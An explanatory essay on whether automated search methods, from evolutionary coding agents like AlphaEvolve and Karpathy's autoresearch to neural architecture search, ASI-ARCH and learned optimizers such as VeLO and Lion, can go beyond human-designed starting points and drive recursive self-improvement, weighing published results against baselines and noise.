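Where the gradient is zero, the loss may curve up or down in each direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, and there is still a way down. As a rough illustration, suppose each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then a quarter of zero-gradient points are local optima when there are two weights, and about one in 10^30 when there are 100.

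The directions in a real network aren't independent, and the share that curve upwards rises as the loss falls. In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues used results from statistical physics to argue that flat points with high loss are therefore almost always saddle points, and that most local optima have a loss close to the best possible. They tested small networks that classified small images, and found that flat points with higher loss had more downward directions. Saddle points can still slow training, because the ground around them is nearly level.

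This argument doesn't automatically apply to program code. Changing a weight by a millionth usually changes the loss only slightly, and gradient descent can adjust a billion weights together in a direction that lowers the loss. Edits to code are discrete, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. A test that returns one number also doesn't show which lines of the program to change. A larger program allows more possible edits, so it may have more ways out of a local optimum, but the search still has to find one among a huge number of edits that break the program. The success of ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about an outer loop that rewrites code.

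### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Evolution has no gradient either, and it makes changes that look like leaps at first. The best-studied example comes from the biologist Richard Lenski, who started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in 1988 and has frozen samples at regular intervals since. The bacteria fed on glucose, but the liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so.

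Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages, and reported the results in 2008. Some restarted populations evolved the ability again, but only those from samples taken at 20,000 generations or later. One or more earlier changes had made the ability easier to evolve without producing it. The team later sequenced the bacteria and found that the decisive mutation had placed a copy of a citrate-transport gene at a point in the DNA where it was active in the presence of oxygen. The first bacteria to eat citrate grew poorly on it, and further mutations improved their growth.

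In terms of the switches, the population could keep its early changes because they were useful for something else or did little harm. A large change can therefore build on small ones, even if the early scores gave no sign of it. But the 30,000-generation wait is a poor measure of how hard the change is. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food, and citrate-eaters appeared in as few as 12 generations. Rewarding a change directly can greatly shorten the search, if people know what to reward.

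### Language models as proposers

Whether a design is a local optimum depends on which changes count as a single step. A search that flips one switch at a time gets stuck at the program that scores 5, but a programmer who knows that the three switches belong together can flip them all at once and reach 9. Even partial knowledge helps a lot, since narrowing 100 candidate switches down to 10 leaves only 120 triples to test.

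Large language models are trained on a great deal of code and research, so they can supply some of this knowledge. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presented a system that uses them in an evolutionary search. A person first writes a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system then keeps a population of programs, puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and asks Google's Gemini models to change them. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the good ones enter the population and appear in later prompts. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system can use islands or MAP-Elites to keep the programs from becoming too similar.

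AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers uses 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for tables of complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that uses gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. The improvements took 15 mutations and changed the program's optimizer, starting weights and loss function, among other parts. The final program is very different from the starting one, but that doesn't prove the search escaped a local optimum, because hill climbing can also take 15 steps if each one scores better than the last.

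Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These problems have exact evaluators, so an improvement can't come from measurement noise.

The results on Google's own computers are closer to recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up one of the kernels (small programs that a chip runs over and over) used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of the model it relies on.

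These two percentages also imply a limit on that gain. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this cut total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for a little over 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. To halve the training time, AlphaEvolve would need 69 savings of 1% each, spread over many parts of the system.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A neural network had found workable solutions to a problem in running power grids in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised that to over 88%. Some of these gains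 are much larger than 1%, which suggests that code has more room for improvement when many experts have not already optimized it.

But all of these figures come from the company that sells the system, which also picked the examples. METR warns that reports of this kind are biased towards successes and that it is hard to compare the AI's contribution with human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which goals and scores would guide it to valid solutions. In these projects, people still did much of the work of designing the evaluator.

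### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. This is hill climbing with changes proposed by a language model rather than made at random.

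Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and Fortune (2026) reports that it completed 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied the changes, found on a 12-layer model, to a 24-layer one. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his small-model project, tracks how quickly it can match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. In his notes on the *Leaderboard*, he reports that the changes "easily translated" and cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%, or about 0.6% for each change.

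The transfer matters because a search that keeps the best of 700 results will also keep some lucky ones. Karpathy trained the same model seven times with identical settings. Its scores on a set of 22 tests ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2's 0.2565. The loss that autoresearch uses is less noisy, but an improvement of half a percent could still be due to chance. After the 20 changes, five runs of the larger model averaged 0.269, even though they trained on less data than before. So at least some of the gains were real and did not depend on the model's size.

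Changes that help a model of one size don't always help a larger one. In the same project, Karpathy tested a 12-layer model to choose how much text to process between weight updates, but a 26-layer model worked better with twice as much. A commenter on the online forum Hacker News raised a similar risk with five-minute runs. A change may speed up the first few minutes of training but lead to a worse model in the end, and an agent that judges changes by short runs would keep it.

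The same notes describe a change found by a person that saved more than twice as much time as the agent's 20 changes together. Shortly before the autoresearch run, nanochat switched to a different collection of training text, and this was the main reason the time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried other collections many times without success before a contributor found one that worked. The published version of autoresearch doesn't let the agent change the data, so the agent could not have made this switch.

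On the forum, some readers dismissed autoresearch as an expensive way to tune hyperparameters, the settings, such as step size, that people choose before training. Karpathy rejected this because the agent can change any part of the code and learns from earlier results. But he conceded that, without more specific instructions, it seems to "default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning." In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the competition to speed up NanoGPT's training. It again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers, and some of this helped. Training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

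### Escaping, or collecting nearby gains?

Autoresearch never keeps a version that scores worse, so it can escape a local optimum only if a single edit contains all the changes needed. In its second round, the agent could make these larger edits because it had another project to copy from, where people had already done the searching.

More computing power helps in a different way, by letting the agent test combinations of settings. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs, gave the agent 16 chips, and it then tested 10 to 13 versions at once. This meant it could notice effects that changing one setting at a time would miss. Three on/off settings, for example, have eight combinations, so one batch can cover them all. But the agent still has to guess which three settings to test together, and about 910 experiments reduced loss by a modest 2.87% overall.

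*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It recorded 121 runs of four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and classified every edit. Tuning was the most common kind. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were 1.55 times as high. For instance, if 20% of other edits helped, about 28% of structural ones would. Most of the edits were therefore of the less productive kinds.

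To find out how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the runs on mathematics and adjusted only the numbers in them. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses the next values to try based on earlier results, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full 100-round run. In one case, the run had ended with a score of 0.521, and the tuned program reached 0.886.

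The second half of such a run seems to be mostly a slow way of tuning numbers. Structural changes could still be important, because a program from the middle of a run already contains the ones the search made earlier. But the search does look stuck in another respect, because about 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted before. This share rose over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. A language model doesn't automatically remember what an earlier round tried, so a better record of deleted code might fix part of the problem.

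Some of the gains were not real improvements. For the programming contests, the researchers also scored the programs on private tests that the systems had never used. Two of the four systems did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of the problems, although their public scores had risen. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points this way while another gained 1,606. A search that keeps improving a faulty score can therefore move away from the designs people want without getting stuck.

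Human researchers also make many gains in small steps. An April 2026 note by METR classifies 77 records in the NanoGPT competition by the depth of the ideas behind them. Over almost two years, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Shallow changes, such as switching to a newer library, and moderate ones, which need some expertise, together cut the time by a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas cut it by a further factor of 1.5. METR credits AI agents with a share in four of the records, none of which relied on a deep idea, but adds that four recent human records chosen at random would look much the same.

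By these numbers, small steps are enough for most of the progress in this competition. But the records also depend on ideas from elsewhere. Techniques that people imported from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the competition a factor of 1.6. One contestant gained 30% by adopting a new library for attention, which was easy only because other people had built it. So a step that counts as shallow in one project can rely on a large advance that somebody else made, much as the citrate-eaters depended on changes from thousands of generations earlier.

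Agents have since made more progress on a version of the task that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs over two weeks, which lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In the company's follow-up, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best of 18 AI models reached 2,726. The changes that worked improved the optimizer, for example by limiting the size of updates and averaging the weights near the end of training. These changes went beyond tuning existing settings, but they belong to families of methods that researchers already knew.

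Returns also fell quickly in that best run. Based on the published figures, it started at about 3,290 steps. The agent saved 280 steps on the first day, then needed most of the next eight days to save another 284. That still left it 126 steps above a claimed record of 2,600.

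## Does automated network design go beyond what its designers supplied?

The agents that sped up NanoGPT's training worked on a transformer, a design that people had chosen. Neural architecture search is meant to automate that choice by searching through possible network layouts. If it could find a design as valuable as the transformer, a qualitative leap would no longer depend on human researchers.

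Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a search into three parts:

- **The search space** is the set of designs that the search may consider.
- **The search strategy** picks the next design to try.
- **Performance estimation** gives each design a score, ideally without the full cost of training it.

People usually define the search space, and they can put a lot of knowledge into it. If they allow only arrangements of layers that already work well, even a design picked at random may be good. A strong result is therefore weak evidence that the search itself helped, until someone compares it with random designs from the same space.

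### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller was a small LSTM that described an image-recognition network as a list of choices. For each layer, it chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their number from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer, or about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks, not counting the choice of which earlier layers feed into each one.

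A program then built the network, trained it on 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and tested it on 5,000 others. The controller's reward was the cube of the network's accuracy, which widens the gaps between good designs. An accuracy of 90% gives a reward of 0.73, and 95% gives 0.86. If a design's reward was above the recent average, the training method made the controller more likely to repeat the choices that produced it, and if the reward was below average, less likely.

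The controller went through 12,800 networks this way, with 800 training at once on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the time as two weeks. That is about 11,000 GPU-days, or 30 years on a single chip.

With only these choices, the search found a 15-layer network that misclassified 5.50% of the test images. Zoph and Le then let the controller also choose how far each filter moves at every step. The larger space contained all the designs in the smaller one, yet the search ended with a worse network, at 6.01%. They next gave the search more help by fixing the positions of two layers that shrink the image and having the controller design blocks of three layers, which lowered the error to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which made the network five times as large and cut the error to 3.65%,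 compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for the best one. The search came close to the best human work, but it passed the similar human design only after Zoph and Le decided to make the network bigger.

Zoph and Le also searched for a new recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at each word. The controller combined additions, multiplications and four simple functions, which allowed about 6 × 10^16 cells, and the search tried up to 15,000. They judged the cells by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 62 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words. The new cell reached 62.4, while the best earlier result was 66.0. It also slightly improved Google's translation system when it replaced the LSTM cell there. Random search found worse cells than the controller did, so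 the controller had learned something useful about which cells to try.

### How weight sharing and DARTS cut the cost

Most of the computing time went into training every candidate from scratch, then discarding its weights. In 2018, a method called ENAS avoided this by sharing weights between candidates. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) explains that every candidate becomes part of a single giant "super-network". To score a design, the program switches on only the parts that the design uses and tests them with their existing weights. ENAS reduced the computing time for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one.

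DARTS, from the same year, also used gradient descent to choose the design. Wherever the network could use one of several operations, DARTS runs all of them and takes a weighted average of the results, for example 50% from the first, 30% from the second and 20% from the third. A small change in these percentages changes the loss slightly, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the ordinary weights. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest percentage and deletes the others. Adjusting the percentages gradually avoids one of the main difficulties of searching program code, where an edit can't be partly made.

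These savings had drawbacks. Shared weights have to serve many designs at once, so a design may score badly because the weights suit other designs better. The network that DARTS delivers also differs from the mixture it trains. Because running every operation takes a lot of memory, DARTS searches with a small network and then builds a larger one from the result. It designs only a cell, a block of layers that the network repeats. People decide how many cells to use and how to stack them.

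### Random designs as a test of the search

Early papers compared their methods with random search but tried few random designs. ENAS's developers tried one, and DARTS's developers tried 24 on images. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about as much computing power. The first version of random search trained many random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 700 designs. The second version also picked designs at random but scored them with shared weights.

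The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The first two methods trained each candidate separately and used different search spaces, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Cost in GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Trained controller (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
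| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| The DARTS paper's random search | 4 | 3.29% |

DARTS was better than random search with shared weights by 0.07 percentage points. But when Li and Talwalkar ran that random search six times, the results ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so a gap this small means little. In language modeling, DARTS reached a perplexity of 55.9, which falls between the 55.5 and 56.5 that random search reached in two runs.

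In the same comparison on language, where lower scores are better, an ordinary LSTM with better protection against memorizing its training text scored 57.3, well ahead of the 62.4 for Zoph and Le's network, and used less than half as many weights. An LSTM with a redesigned output layer scored 54.4, better than every automatic search in the comparison. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of the 12 papers presenting new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018 included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

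Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even weaker baseline in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They picked one random design, trained it fully, and repeated this with ten random seeds, without choosing the best. On language, these designs averaged a perplexity of 60.1. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6, and a third method called NAO 62.0, which was significantly worse than picking at random. On images, all three methods did better than random designs, but by at most 0.42 percentage points.

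To find out why, Yu and colleagues reduced the language space to 32 designs, trained each one ten times, and compared the true ranking with the ranking from shared weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of designs, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Tau was −0.004 in the language space. In a space of image networks it was 0.195, which means that the ranking from shared weights put the better of two designs first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

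This problem with the evaluator explains much of the failure. When Yu and colleagues trained the search methods on image networks without shared weights, the methods beat random choice by a significant margin. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, also concludes that random search is less efficient than guided search, so the failure does not show that guided search is useless. Scoring networks with shared weights saved computing power but lost much of the information that the search needed.

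The other explanation is that people's design choices had left very little for the search to improve. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random designs on five image datasets. For each method, they used the same training procedure for eight designs it had found and eight random designs from its search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the designs found by search were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

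They then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst classified 96.18% of the images correctly and the best 97.56%. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. How people had arranged the cells mattered more than what the search put inside them, and how people trained the network mattered even more. Changing from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate raised accuracy by over three points. With the elaborate recipe, the best of eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the best published result.

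So the good scores from these years are poor evidence that automatic search can go beyond its designers. The best and worst designs differed so little that even an excellent search method could not have stood out. A fairer test needs a search space with many bad designs and perhaps a few surprising ones.

### Primer and the search over smaller parts

The search in *Primer* (2021) went some way beyond what its designers supplied by rearranging the basic operations in the program that defines a transformer, instead of choosing among ready-made layers. The resulting model needed less than half the computation of an ordinary transformer to reach the same quality on the task used for the search. The gains were equally large with other code, other data and other ways of training, so they were not specific to the original test.

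Primer's developers then checked which changes were generally useful, and two stood out. The first squares the output of a function inside each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so −2 still becomes 0 but 3 becomes 9. The second adds to attention a small convolution that blends the information at each word with the same kind of information at nearby words. Both are easy to add to an existing transformer, and the developers recommend a version with only these two changes.

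Primer is better evidence for automated design than the CIFAR-10 results. Its total gain compares well with most of the individual human refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The search also found a change, squaring a number, that the usual menus of layers would not have included. But the network is still a transformer, so the search improved an idea that people had supplied rather than replacing it. Its gain is also tiny next to the factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer itself at large scale.

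Other researchers have applied searches over basic operations to the learning rule as well as the network.

### ASI-ARCH

Language models removed the need for a menu, because they can write the code for any network they can describe. The most ambitious claim for this approach came in July 2025 from a paper titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (cited under that title in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). The paper, since retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presents ASI-ARCH, a system that looks for better forms of linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, every word attends to every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. With linear attention, the work only doubles.

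OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-4.1 did the research. In each round, one part of the system picked a successful earlier design, proposed a change and wrote the code. A second part trained the network and fixed programming errors, and a third analysed the results for later rounds. The system could also consult about 150 notes summarizing some 100 papers by human researchers on linear attention.

Candidates had to pass a series of tests at increasing sizes:

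| Stage | Network size | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million weights | 1,773 experiments, of which 1,350 beat the baseline |
| Verification | 340 million weights | About 150 tested, of which 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion weights | 5 |

The baseline was DeltaNet, a human design. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days, less than a tenth of what Zoph and Le's search had used on older chips. In the final test, the best new design averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet. Its gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet was almost three times the gain made by Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

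The details make this less impressive. Eight of the 14 benchmarks had guided the search, and six were new. The best design gained 1.52 points on the first eight but only 0.25 on the new ones, as we would expect if part of the gain came from selecting designs that happened to suit those eight. One of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by just 0.07 points overall and scored below Mamba2. The benchmarks are also noisy at this size. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mainly because of a poor result on one benchmark.

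The new designs were slower too. In Xu and colleagues' speed test, they needed at least 42% more memory than DeltaNet and processed 18% to 32% less text per second during training, so DeltaNet could have learned from 21% to 48% more text in the same time. The performance comparison used the same amount of text for every network, so it doesn't show which would perform best with the same amount of computing time, which is what matters to a company with a fixed number of chips.

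### Counting discoveries

Xu and colleagues plot the number of state-of-the-art designs against the number of experiments and get nearly a straight line. They conclude from this that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries, "with no saturation in sight."

The line is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how many designs passed a test, not how good they were. About 76% of the small networks beat DeltaNet, and about 70% of those tested at the middle size counted as state of the art. If a steady share of candidates passes a fixed test, the count rises in a straight line even when the later designs are no better than the earlier ones.

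Xu and colleagues also report that the average loss and benchmark scores of the best 50 designs kept improving after the first 900 experiments. This is more relevant, but the average of the best 50 tends to improve with more attempts even if each attempt is independent. Li and Talwalkar's approach would test whether learning from earlier results contributed, by comparing these designs with the same number proposed by the same language model without access to those results. Even taken at face value, a straight line describes a search that doesn't speed up, which corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation.

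Another difficulty is that a third of each design's score came from a language model that judged qualities such as elegance and novelty. The other two thirds depended on measured improvements, but the formula compressed large ones, so the model's opinion counted for more as the search went on. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately to encourage variety, but Chen and colleagues, in their survey, place a model's opinion among the weakest evaluators. The system also discarded any network whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

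### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of the designs to its source. It attributed 51.7% of components to the notes on human papers, 38.2% to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas fell to 6.6%, while the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. Because a language model assigned the labels, the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the overall pattern fits the designs, which mostly combine familiar parts such as convolutions and gates (switches that control how much information passes through). The system's progress seems to have come from learning which known ideas work well together.

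Combining existing parts is still useful. Xu and colleagues turned the patterns into rules and applied them to three other kinds of network, which improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. People also arrived at the transformer by combining parts that already existed.

Their later experiments with newer models give an idea of how much the surrounding system contributes. They ran ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, with the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced usable designs in 37.4% of attempts and cut the loss by up to 6.4%, compared with 8.3% and up to 0.9% for OpenEvolve. The difference therefore came from the harness that people had built for this task. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 compiled the notes on the literature, and the search did about as well as it did with notes people had prepared. AI could therefore take over that job too,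 although people had written the papers it summarized.

Newer systems leave more of the setup to a language model. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model designs a starting network and the space around it, which a conventional search then explores. Earlier researchers had found that a starting point helps, but theirs was designed by humans. *EvoTreeNAD* (September 2026) begins with no starting network or defined search space. Its language model writes complete networks, then modifies them using a record of each design's ancestors. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's autoresearch, argues that a fixed search space makes little sense when research also changes the optimizer and the loss. Including these changes seems the more promising direction, since Yang and colleagues found that training matters more than layout.

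People still supply the starting material, but it now comes from a language model trained on thousands of papers about human-designed networks instead of an explicit list of permitted layers. This makes it harder to tell how far a search has gone beyond its designers, because nobody can sample random designs from everything a language model might write. It also makes the limits much wider, since the model can combine ideas from different fields that no single team would have listed together.

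### Has a better network improved the search?

The loop is recursive only if a network that the search finds improves the next search. Zoph and Le came close to the conditions for this in 2016. Their controller was an LSTM, and it found a cell that performed better than the LSTM's. They released the new cell for other programmers to use but didn't rebuild the controller with it. Rebuilding it would probably have helped little, since the controller was tiny and nearly all the computing power went into training the candidate networks. A better controller could have helped only by reducing the number of candidates needed.

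ASI-ARCH has a much wider gap between the model doing the search and the networks it designs. Those networks had at most 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 15 billion tokens, far too little for them to replace o3 as the researcher. Xu and colleagues later used newer language models, but other companies had developed those without using any of the 105 designs. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini is closer to a closed loop, but it only sped up the training of an existing architecture.

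For a new architecture to help find its successor, a company would have to train a large language model that uses it and then have that model run the next search. This may already have happened, but the leading companies publish little about how they build their models. Primer's result and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues can be combined to give a rough estimate of the benefit. If an architecture doubled training efficiency at full scale, the calibration implies that its developers' research effort would rise by about 48%. The next doubling would then arrive sooner than the first only if finding it took less than 48% more research.

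## Can a system learn a better way to learn than backpropagation?

The networks in all of these searches learned their weights through backpropagation and gradient descent, which people designed. A better learning rule would help every network trained with it, including one that looks for better learning rules. Researchers call this work meta-learning, which means training a system to become better at learning new tasks.

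Meta-learning can change three parts of training. A learned optimizer changes how training uses the gradient that backpropagation computes. A learned objective changes the loss whose gradient backpropagation computes. A replacement for backpropagation uses another method to determine which way each weight should move. Most of the successes so far are learned optimizers and objectives, which still need backpropagation.

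### One step of the outer loop

All three kinds of meta-learning use a pair of loops:

Inner loop: w ← w + U(g; θ)

Outer loop: θ ← θ − η × dL/dθ

Here U is the learning rule, θ is its set of adjustable numbers, w is the network's weights, and g is the gradient or whatever other information the rule receives. L is the network's loss after training with the rule, usually averaged over many tasks, and η is the step size of the outer loop.

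In the earlier network with one weight, the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1. The learning rule is gradient descent with step size θ. The gradient is −16, so one inner step changes w to 1 + 16θ and the loss to (32θ − 4)². When θ is 0.05, that loss is 5.76. Its slope with respect to θ is 64(32θ − 4), or −153.6, so a slightly larger θ would lower the loss. With its own step size η at 0.0001, the outer loop raises θ to about 0.065. One inner step from w = 1 then gives a loss of 3.64 instead of 5.76.

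One common way to find that slope is to backpropagate through the whole inner training run, treating each step as another layer. Another, called evolution strategies, only compares the final losses of runs with different rules. With θ at 0.06 the final loss is 4.33, and with θ at 0.04 it is 7.40. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives −153.6 again. For a rule with thousands of parameters, researchers randomly nudge all of them at once and average over many runs, which gives a noisy estimate. They often accept the noise because the result of a long training run can be so sensitive to the rule that the exact slope is of little use.

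If the outer loop continues, θ settles at 0.125, which solves this task in a single step. But if the input is 4 and the right answer is 12, the same rule triples the error at every step, and training diverges. A rule that works perfectly on its training tasks can be useless on slightly different ones, which has been the main difficulty for learned optimizers.

### From synaptic rules to VeLO

Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed writing a formula for how a synapse changes and tuning its few parameters automatically. The formula used only information available at the synapse, such as the activity of the neurons on either side, so it was also an early attempt to replace backpropagation. They tuned the parameters with existing methods, including gradient descent, and tested the approach on tiny tasks.

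In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their rule was a small LSTM that took the gradient for one weight as input and output a change to that weight. Because it handled each weight separately, it could train networks of different sizes. They trained the LSTM by backpropagating through short inner runs, and used Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, to update the LSTM's own weights. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient.

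The LSTM beat Adam on tasks like those it had practised on, but it failed when the researchers replaced the smooth function inside the practice networks with one that sets negative numbers to zero.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome this with far more training in *VeLO*, named after their versatile learned optimizer. VeLO uses a very small network to compute the change to each weight. A larger LSTM sets that network's own weights separately for each table of weights in the model being trained. The LSTM also receives the training loss and how much of the run is left. The team trained VeLO on a huge variety of randomly generated tasks, including image classifiers and language models, using evolution strategies to adjust it according to the loss at the end of each run. This took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total.

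On all 83 test tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the 83 tasks, a single run with VeLO beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

However, these tasks were small and similar to VeLO's practice tasks, and the comparison with Adam was lenient. Metz and colleagues also report a harder comparison, on 109 tasks, with the best of several Adam variants that included schedules for changing the step size. VeLO's median speed-up in that comparison was 2.2 times. On the worst 5% of tasks, the Adam variants needed at most a fiftieth of the steps to match VeLO's result.

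VeLO also fell behind on models with more than roughly 500 million weights, although few of its practice tasks had been even 5% that large. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much text per step. Its performance also declined in runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, it only learned to make the robot stand still.

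### The 2023 re-test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. They set a target for each task and checked which optimizers reached it within a time limit. The hand-designed optimizers used default settings.

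| | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets reached on training data | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Targets reached on new data | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

VeLO was trained to reduce the loss on training data, but it did worst of the three at this. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this may explain its success on new data. In several of the tasks, further training eventually only memorizes the examples, and VeLO may have stopped before that stage because it reduced the loss more slowly and by less. On the photographs, networks trained with VeLO classified 72.9% of new images correctly, compared with 69.9% for Adam and 77.5% for a run with tuned settings.

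They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because a user has to tell it how long the run will be. When they gave it the full length, it reached the training target for molecules but not for advertisements. When they gave it 75% of that length, the results reversed.

Four tasks are a small sample, and VeLO's developers had reported that it matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks from the same benchmark. But the re-test weakens the case that VeLO saves compute overall. If VeLO halved the compute needed for training, users would have to apply it to work that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months before it saved as much compute as was used to create it. Without a reliable speed-up, it might never save that much.

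### Lion, a formula found by program search

An outer loop can also search for a short formula that people can read. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search over programs, starting from AdamW, another variant of Adam. They then simplified the best program by hand and called the result Lion.

Lion keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, mixes in the latest gradient and uses only the sign of the result. If the results for two weights are 0.3 and −0.002, Lion lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. It uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computation for some large image models by up to a factor of five and performed similarly to Adam or better on language models.

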